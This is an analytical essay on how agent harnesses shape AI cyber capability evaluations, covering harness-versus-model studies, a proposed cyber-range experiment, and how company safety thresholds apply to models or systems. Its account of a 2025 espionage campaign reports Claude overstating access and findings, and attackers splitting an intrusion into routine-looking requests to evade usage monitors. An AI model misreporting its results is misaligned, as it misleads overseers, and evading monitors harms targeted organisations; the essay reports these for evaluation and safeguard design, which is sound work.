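The average for Opus combines two opposite effects that almost cancel out when weighted by the number of tasks. Opus scored 9.0 points lower with Anthropic's harness than with the other one on 61 tasks that involved changing existing software, but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and presents it as a pattern for others to test, although a shuffling test suggests that so large a contrast would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both harnesses, so those problems can't show whether the harness matters for it. The task pool was also unusual, because 24 of the 80 tasks were included because the two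 companies' own model-harness pairings had produced different results on them in an earlier run.

### Why the results disagree

Task type explains some of the disagreement. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more elaborate harness helps less as models improve. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in OpenCode, a full-featured coding harness, and in mini-SWE-agent, which provides little more than a command line. On 300 software repairs, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6.00 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. But on two benchmarks with more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program from scratch, only the stronger models consistently gained from OpenCode. They suggest that strong models no longer need help with software repair because it follows a fairly fixed routine, while open-ended work gives a capable model more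 ways to use the extra tools.

Model strength therefore has no simple effect on how much the harness matters. On repairs, DeepSeek's models did not follow Qwen's smooth decline. OpenCode barely helped the weakest model, helped those in the middle more, and barely changed the strongest one's score (34.3% against 33.7%). A model may need some minimum ability before it can use an elaborate harness. On Harness-Bench, higher-scoring models varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). On GAIA's easier questions, excluding spoiled attempts, the gap between harnesses fell from 25 points for Anthropic's smallest model to 3 for its largest. On the harder questions, the largest model had the widest gap. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are mostly interested in strong models on hard tasks, so they cannot assume that harness effects will fade as models improve.

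The studies also chose very different sets of harnesses. Nine of the ten models on Harness-Bench had gaps of only 5.0 to 9.5 points across seven established harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three established harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and found that none led consistently. Averaged over four models on 445 software repairs, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). METR's earlier comparison of well-tuned harnesses also found no significant differences.

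Some pairings of model and harness were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses, probably because it did not prompt the model to continue when a length limit cut off a reply, which ended 34 runs. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on a set of 45 hard repairs.

Liu and Han's most useful addition was to rerun the same model and harness with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lack. On the 45 hard repairs, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as the unchanged rerun. Changing the model altered 26%. Liu and Han also calculated that with 45 tasks, their tests would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the tests would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

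By that standard, several of the findings above are fragile. Hu and colleagues report that Qwen's lead shrank from 6.00 to 2.67 points on 300 tasks. That is a drop from 18 tasks to 8, which might disappear if the tests were rerun. Arjmandi's intervals are wide enough to include a difference of several points in either direction, so "no clear difference" does not mean the harnesses were equally good.

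### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model, at least for long tasks and models of similar ability. They point out that the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it was run in Claude Code instead.

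They then ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The variance in scores between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. In six of nine comparisons, switching harnesses reversed which of two models scored higher. The harness accounts for about 88% of the variation among the nine average scores, the model for only 3%, and the interaction between the two for the rest.

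Other studies report different results. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Liu and Han cite figures from Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark of professional tasks, and *Doc2Harness* (2026) gives figures for Claw-SWE-Bench, a set of coding tasks. Hu and colleagues use figures from a public leaderboard. The table shows the range of scores in each case.

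| Comparison | Range across harnesses, same model | Range across models, same harness |
|---|---|---|
| Three-by-three grid on SWE-bench Verified | 8.5 to 13.0 points | 2.5 to 5.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified leaderboard | 19.4 points | 22.8 points |
| Claw-SWE-Bench | 27.4 points | 29.4 points |
| 50 command-line tasks | 2 to 8 points | 4 to 10 points |
| Agents' Last Exam | 4.9 points | 16.8 points |

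Only in the three-by-three grid did the harness clearly matter more than the model, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues' design made this result likely. They chose three models because a leaderboard had ranked them close together, but built harnesses that differed widely. The plainest lacked retries, checks and a way to shorten a long history, while the fullest had all three and could also return to an earlier state. Their claim is explicitly about models of similar ability, so the test is fair, but an evaluator who compared three polished harnesses and a wide range of models would probably get the opposite result.

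The other rows have problems too. Agents' Last Exam compared twelve models but only five harnesses, and a larger group tends to have a wider range of scores. Liu and Han report that one harness scored 19.1% on Claw-SWE-Bench with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so some differences between harnesses may reflect how well each was connected.

The comparison also depends on where analysts count the interaction between model and harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues say that the harness and the interaction together outweigh the model, but the interaction belongs to the pair and could just as well be added to the model's share. Wang and colleagues prove that it contributes equally to the average variation between harnesses and the average variation between models, so only the main effects determine which is larger.

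A poor or badly matched harness can lower a model's success rate by more than the gap between that model and its nearest rivals. Among competent harnesses, the success rate usually depends more on the model than on the harness. Token use can depend more on the harness. Vats and Golev found that one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. In a dangerous capability evaluation, this can also affect the success rate, because a harness that uses more tokens exhausts a fixed budget sooner.

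Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding and general office tasks. Kapoor and colleagues left cybersecurity to future work because the benchmarks were hard to integrate. Vats and Golev included six security tasks, but each harness solved only one or two in twelve attempts, too few successes to compare the harnesses. The harness may matter more in cyber evaluations, since a macro can carry out a whole stage of an attack, while coding harnesses differ mostly in convenience. But the newest models have completed cyber ranges without macros, which suggests that the harness's contribution to performance may already be shrinking. Settling this requires an experiment that crosses models with harnesses on a cyber range.

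### A design for one cyber range

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what a new model contributes on the freight company range. A compact design would cross three factors:

- The decision-maker is a script with no inside knowledge of the network, a weaker model or the new model.
- The harness offers a plain shell, convenient tools that leave the choice of attack method to the model, or full macros. With the plain shell, the script is a conventional attack program.
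- The network is either the original or a changed version, in which the names and layout are new and the password in the maintenance log leads nowhere.

The grid has 18 combinations. Starting privileges, success signals and memory from earlier attempts stay the same in all of them. The evaluator then varies each of these three factors separately, using only the new model in its best harness, because crossing all three with the grid would require 144 combinations.

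Estimating an interaction takes many runs because it combines the uncertainty of four success rates. In the two-by-two example, 20 runs of each pairing would give a 95% interval of roughly −63 to +13 points for an interaction of −25. The evaluator would need about 93 runs of each pairing to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Running each pairing 50 times on each network would provide 100 runs, if the interaction is similar on both. With two models and three harnesses, this would take 600 runs, or about $51,000 at the $85 that AISI paid for a long range run with Claude Opus. An evaluator who cannot afford this could drop the middle harness, but then could not separate the effect of a missing macro from that of an awkward shell.

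The evaluator should mix the runs of all the combinations in random order over the same days, because Kapoor and colleagues found that companies sometimes change the model behind an unchanged name. Machine names, addresses and passwords should vary randomly from run to run, but every combination should face the same set of variants so that the comparison is fair. Reviewers should read the run records in random order, with the model names removed.

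The evaluator should settle the following before the first scored run:

- The versions of the models and harnesses, and the effort spent on tuning each pairing, which should happen on other ranges.
- The permissions, the budget and the stopping rule. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, match all three across harnesses and leave each harness's own way of working intact.
- Internet access, which should be off. In early runs by Liu and Han with web access, 71% of the Qwen and DeepSeek attempts downloaded the published repair.
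- The definition of success, and a separate record of whether each run ended normally. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues keep the two apart because an agent can finish cleanly without solving the task, or solve it and then crash.
- The treatment of spoiled runs, which made the difference between 14 and 28 points in Starace's study.
- The main comparison and any division of the results by type of task. Arjmandi's contrast between contest problems and other programming would be much stronger evidence if it had been a prediction.

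The evaluator should also repeat a few whole batches unchanged, as Liu and Han did, to see how much the success rates vary when nothing has changed. Different patterns of results would support different explanations when compared against that variation.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The script and both models succeed with macros, and all fail without them | The macros do most of the work |
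| Both models beat the script with macros but fail in the other two harnesses | The models choose well among ready-made steps but cannot carry them out |
| Both models do badly in the shell but about as well with the convenient tools as with macros | The shell was hiding what the models could do |
| The new model succeeds in every harness, and the weaker one only with macros | The new model can do the macros' work itself |
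| Only the new model gains from the macros | Using the macros well takes planning that the weaker model lacks |
| A pairing succeeds on the original network but fails on the changed one | It relied on a cue or a remembered solution, unless the changed network is simply harder |
| Every combination succeeds, or every combination fails | The range is too easy or too hard to divide the credit |

Several of these can be true at once. The new model might carry out every stage itself on the original network and still waste its budget on the useless password in the changed one. The evaluator should therefore publish the success rate of every combination of model and harness along with any share of the credit. Readers who prefer a different baseline can then calculate their own share, which they couldn't do from the published share alone.

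## Whether a safety threshold applies to the model or the system

Companies decide how to respond to a dangerous result using safety thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop development. The same model may reach a threshold in one harness and fall far short of it in another. Even when evaluators know how much the model and the harness each contributed to a result, someone still has to decide which harness to use when applying the threshold.

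### Three positions

One view is that the danger belongs to the whole system, because attackers use tools too and an intrusion does the same harm whether the model or a macro did the hard part. On this view, evaluators should test the model with the strongest harness that an attacker could realistically have. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* argues for testing the model, its tools and the software that coordinates them together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly commits the company to evaluations that use the best harnesses available at the time and are meant to approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of a model.

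The opposing view is that a decision about releasing a model needs evidence about the model itself. After release, other people will run it in harnesses the company has never seen, and a score from today's harness will soon be out of date. The steps the model can carry out by itself are a better guide to how it will perform in the next harness. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since it treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

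A third approach is to report both results, along with how much the harness costs, who can get it, and whether it works with other models and on other targets.

### A rare toolkit and a plain shell

Suppose two models attack the freight company range. Each tries it with a plain shell and with a toolkit that took specialists a year and $2 million to build. Nobody outside the evaluator's office has a copy of the toolkit.

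| | Plain shell | Expert toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2% | 70% |
| Strong model | 65% | 75% |

An evaluator who looks only at the strongest harness compares 70% with 75% and treats the models as about equally dangerous. This judgment is correct if attackers have the toolkit. If they don't, the company may restrict the weak model because of an attack that only the company can carry out.

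An evaluator who looks only at the shell would restrict the strong model and release the weak one. Restricting the strong model is sound, because anyone can get a shell. Releasing the weak one is safe only until the toolkit leaks, after which its success rate would rise from 2% to 70% with no change to its weights. If the model ran only on the company's own servers, the company could then limit access. It could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, so evaluations for an open release should make more pessimistic assumptions about future harnesses.

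Neither evaluator has tested the toolkit with a script in place of the model. If a script using the toolkit succeeded 68% of the time, the weak model would be adding almost nothing, and withholding the model would not remove the threat.

### Cost, availability and transferability

The cost of a harness depends heavily on how often an attacker can use it. Assume that each run costs $100 and that the attacker tries each target once. Cost per success is then

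(cost of building the harness / number of targets + cost of a run) / success rate.

The weak model with the toolkit costs about $286,000 per success with 10 targets and $429 with 10,000. The strong model with a shell costs $154 per success. If somebody published the toolkit, the weak model's cost would fall to $143, slightly below the strong model's.

This calculation assumes that the toolkit works equally well on every target, which is often untrue. For example, Incalmo's macros would be of little use on a network without known flaws. But they transferred easily between models, so restricting any one model would have achieved little.

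Availability is the hardest of the three to judge. An evaluator can check what is public or for sale, but not what a criminal group or an intelligence agency keeps to itself. Strong coding models may also make expert toolkits much easier to build, so a toolkit that is rare today may not stay rare for long. I would treat rarity as a reason to delay restrictions on a weak model and keep retesting it, not as proof that the model is safe.

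### Which safeguards follow

Results from the strongest realistic harness are the better guide to whether any safeguard is needed. Comparing them with results from scripts, other models and plainer harnesses helps to show which safeguard is needed.

| Result | Safeguards it supports | What would do little |
|---|---|---|
| The weak model succeeds only with the toolkit, and a script with the toolkit fails | Vetting who gets the toolkit; retesting the model if it leaks | Restricting this model alone, if other weak models do as well |
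| A script with the toolkit does about as well as the model | Controlling the toolkit; fixing the flaws it uses | Restricting any model |
| The strong model succeeds with a shell | Training it to refuse attacks; vetting users; protecting its weights; monitoring use | Controlling the toolkit |
| The strong model succeeds only from a foothold | Protecting logins; watching for intruders inside the network | Guarding only the network's outer edge |

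OpenAI's plans for Astra, its most capable cyber model at the time, resemble the third row. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At launch, only a small group of testers would be able to use it for advanced cyber work. Automated monitors would also check its reasoning and actions, and could stop a run.

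OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for a model that takes harmful actions nobody authorised. The distinction affects which harness to test. A malicious user chooses the harness, so the company has to guess what it will be. When a model works inside the company, the company chooses the harness and can test that exact system. The company can also make that system safer by removing tools or permissions, which would not stop an outside attacker who supplies their own.

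### The wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI gives two routes to its Critical level for cybersecurity, and either is enough.

| | Finding and exploiting flaws | Carrying out an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | "A tool-augmented model" | "model" |
| Ability | Finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and building working attacks on them | Devising and executing "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" |
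| Target | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | "hardened targets" |
| Human role | "without human intervention" | "given only a high level desired goal" |

The first route mentions tools. The second doesn't, but a model can't execute an attack without them, so the difference probably matters little in practice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also leaves "tool-augmented" out of the first route. When OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in September, it described the level in terms of what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

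The wording does not limit how much of the work the tools may do. Read literally, it means a weak model could meet the threshold by using a macro that found the flaws by itself, although OpenAI also considers the rest of the evidence before deciding.

"Without human intervention" most naturally means that nobody helps during the run. An engineer who tells the agent halfway through which machine to attack has intervened, but it is much less clear that an engineer who wrote the same choice into the harness a week earlier has. The second route is stricter here because instructions that contain a plan of attack go beyond a high-level goal. Neither route rules out starting with some access, so the accidental foothold on Zero Energy did not by itself disqualify the result.

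### Other frameworks and the EU Code

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July applies its thresholds to "AI systems". Two thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research. None covers cyberattacks, although a table of thresholds from January in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) includes a cyber threshold for Anthropic. The misalignment threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". This makes access part of the definition, so the same model could be above the threshold in one job and below it in another.

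Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind uses, sets "critical capability levels" for "models or systems". It defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, as of January, a model reaches the cyber level when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition describes what the model adds to an attack, so the natural comparison is an attack without the model.

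Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code applies to models, and signatories define their risk tiers by model capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, summarises how the company meets the Code and a Californian law. Its highest cyber tier repeats the Critical wording, including "tool-augmented". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, so if a company's policy is unclear about whether a threshold applies to the model or the system, that ambiguity can carry over into law.

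The rules on harnesses and elicitation differ more than the units do.

| Framework | What is explicit | What is left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The best available harnesses, the most capable settings, and a version of the model that rarely refuses | Starting access, attempts, and what counts as human intervention |
| Anthropic | Regular risk reports with evidence about capabilities | How to choose a harness or elicit a model's abilities |
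| Google | An aim to use "appropriate" harnesses and computing power, so as to assess systems that people will probably build with the model | Which harness is appropriate, and how large a budget |
| EU Code | State-of-the-art elicitation, with harnesses and tools that match likely misuse and expected use | The particular harness and budget |

Anthropic's policy was once more specific. According to its change log, the first version included a figure of 1% of computing power for elicitation. In 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries, and the current policy has no equivalent rule for risk reports. The added flexibility is understandable because a fixed method soon becomes outdated, but readers now have less to check a report against.

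The frameworks also handle later changes differently. OpenAI's covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, as well as new agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier. Google's calls for a new full assessment mainly when the model changes, although Google also monitors models after release. If an outsider published the expert toolkit from the earlier example, a company would have to notice it through such monitoring.

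Two other companies' thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum lists them, are closer to the extremes of the debate. One of Meta's is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and it doesn't specify whether the model or the harness does the work. Amazon's is met when a model gives a moderately skilled person substantial help beyond what public research and tools already provide, so it includes a baseline.

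### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Irregular describes the division of work as follows:

- The operators built an automation layer around Claude Code and familiar open-source tools for testing security. Most of their effort went into connecting the parts.
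- Claude carried out most of the intrusion work, including exploring networks, exploiting weaknesses, moving between machines and collecting data.
- People chose the objectives and set rough limits. They also checked whether stolen logins worked and whether findings were worth pursuing, because Claude sometimes claimed access it did not have or presented public information as a discovery.

The campaign supports the system-level view on one important point, that capable attackers do build harnesses. Its harness falls between the rare toolkit and the plain shell, since many of the parts were public but the layer joining them was custom-made.

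The harness also helped the attackers avoid detection by splitting the intrusion into small requests that each looked like routine security work. An evaluation with the safeguards turned off would miss this benefit. A company that monitors usage therefore has to look at sequences of requests, and should test its monitors against harnesses that divide up the work.

The case is much weaker evidence of how much Claude contributed, because nobody has reported running the same automation with a script or a weaker model. The operators were also skilled, so their success doesn't show that a novice could have done the same. Because people had to check the results, the campaign would not count as an attack "without human intervention".

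Anthropic could see the requests that reached its service, but it had no comparable view of what the operators did elsewhere, including work done by hand or with other companies' models. It also chose which details to publish. Anthropic has an interest in appearing vigilant, and a story about a powerful model can serve as advertising. Its admission that Claude overstated its results is more credible because it does not make the product look better. Irregular's article relies on Anthropic's report, so it does not independently confirm the events, and Irregular sells the kind of system-level testing that it recommends.

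### What a report needs to disclose

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies give their agents different tools and prompts, which makes results hard to compare. Readers can account for these differences only if a report describes them.

| Subject | What to disclose | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tools and macros, the choices that fixed code makes, the memory, and the cost and availability of the whole | Crediting the model with the toolkit's decisions |
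| Privileges | Starting access and information, internet access, disabled protections and the presence of defenders | Treating an attack from a foothold as a break-in |
| Budgets | Tokens, time, money, attempts and submissions per run, and the effort spent on tuning | Treating the best of many attempts as typical |
| Interventions | Every human action during a run, with its timing and content | Calling an assisted run autonomous |
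| Baselines | Results for a script, a weaker model and the same model in a plainer harness | Restricting a model that adds little |

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results for each type of risk and its reasons for releasing a model, with redactions where necessary. This does not guarantee that it will publish every item in the table. In the September announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks on them. It described these assessments as "expert-led", but did not explain what the experts did during the runs, how many attempts Astra had or which harness it used. Readers could not tell from the announcement alone whether Astra had met the condition about human intervention. OpenAI left further details of its testing to a later document.

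Publishing the code of an effective attack harness would give it to attackers. A company can instead describe publicly what each part of the harness does and let outside reviewers examine the code and the records of its runs. Anthropic already has a similar arrangement for its risk reports. It discloses when it has redacted something. If a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information important for judging the risk, Anthropic must give outside reviewers a nearly complete version and let them publish their criticisms. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a public or private review of all or part of a report. A cyber result alone would not make a review compulsory unless the Trust asked for one.

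A usable summary for the freight company range could be short: "The new model obtained the payroll file in 13 of 20 runs. It started with an employee's login and a plain shell, and could use up to 50 million tokens per run. Nobody defended the network, and the agent received no human help after the start. With the same login and tools, a script succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and the previous model in 2."
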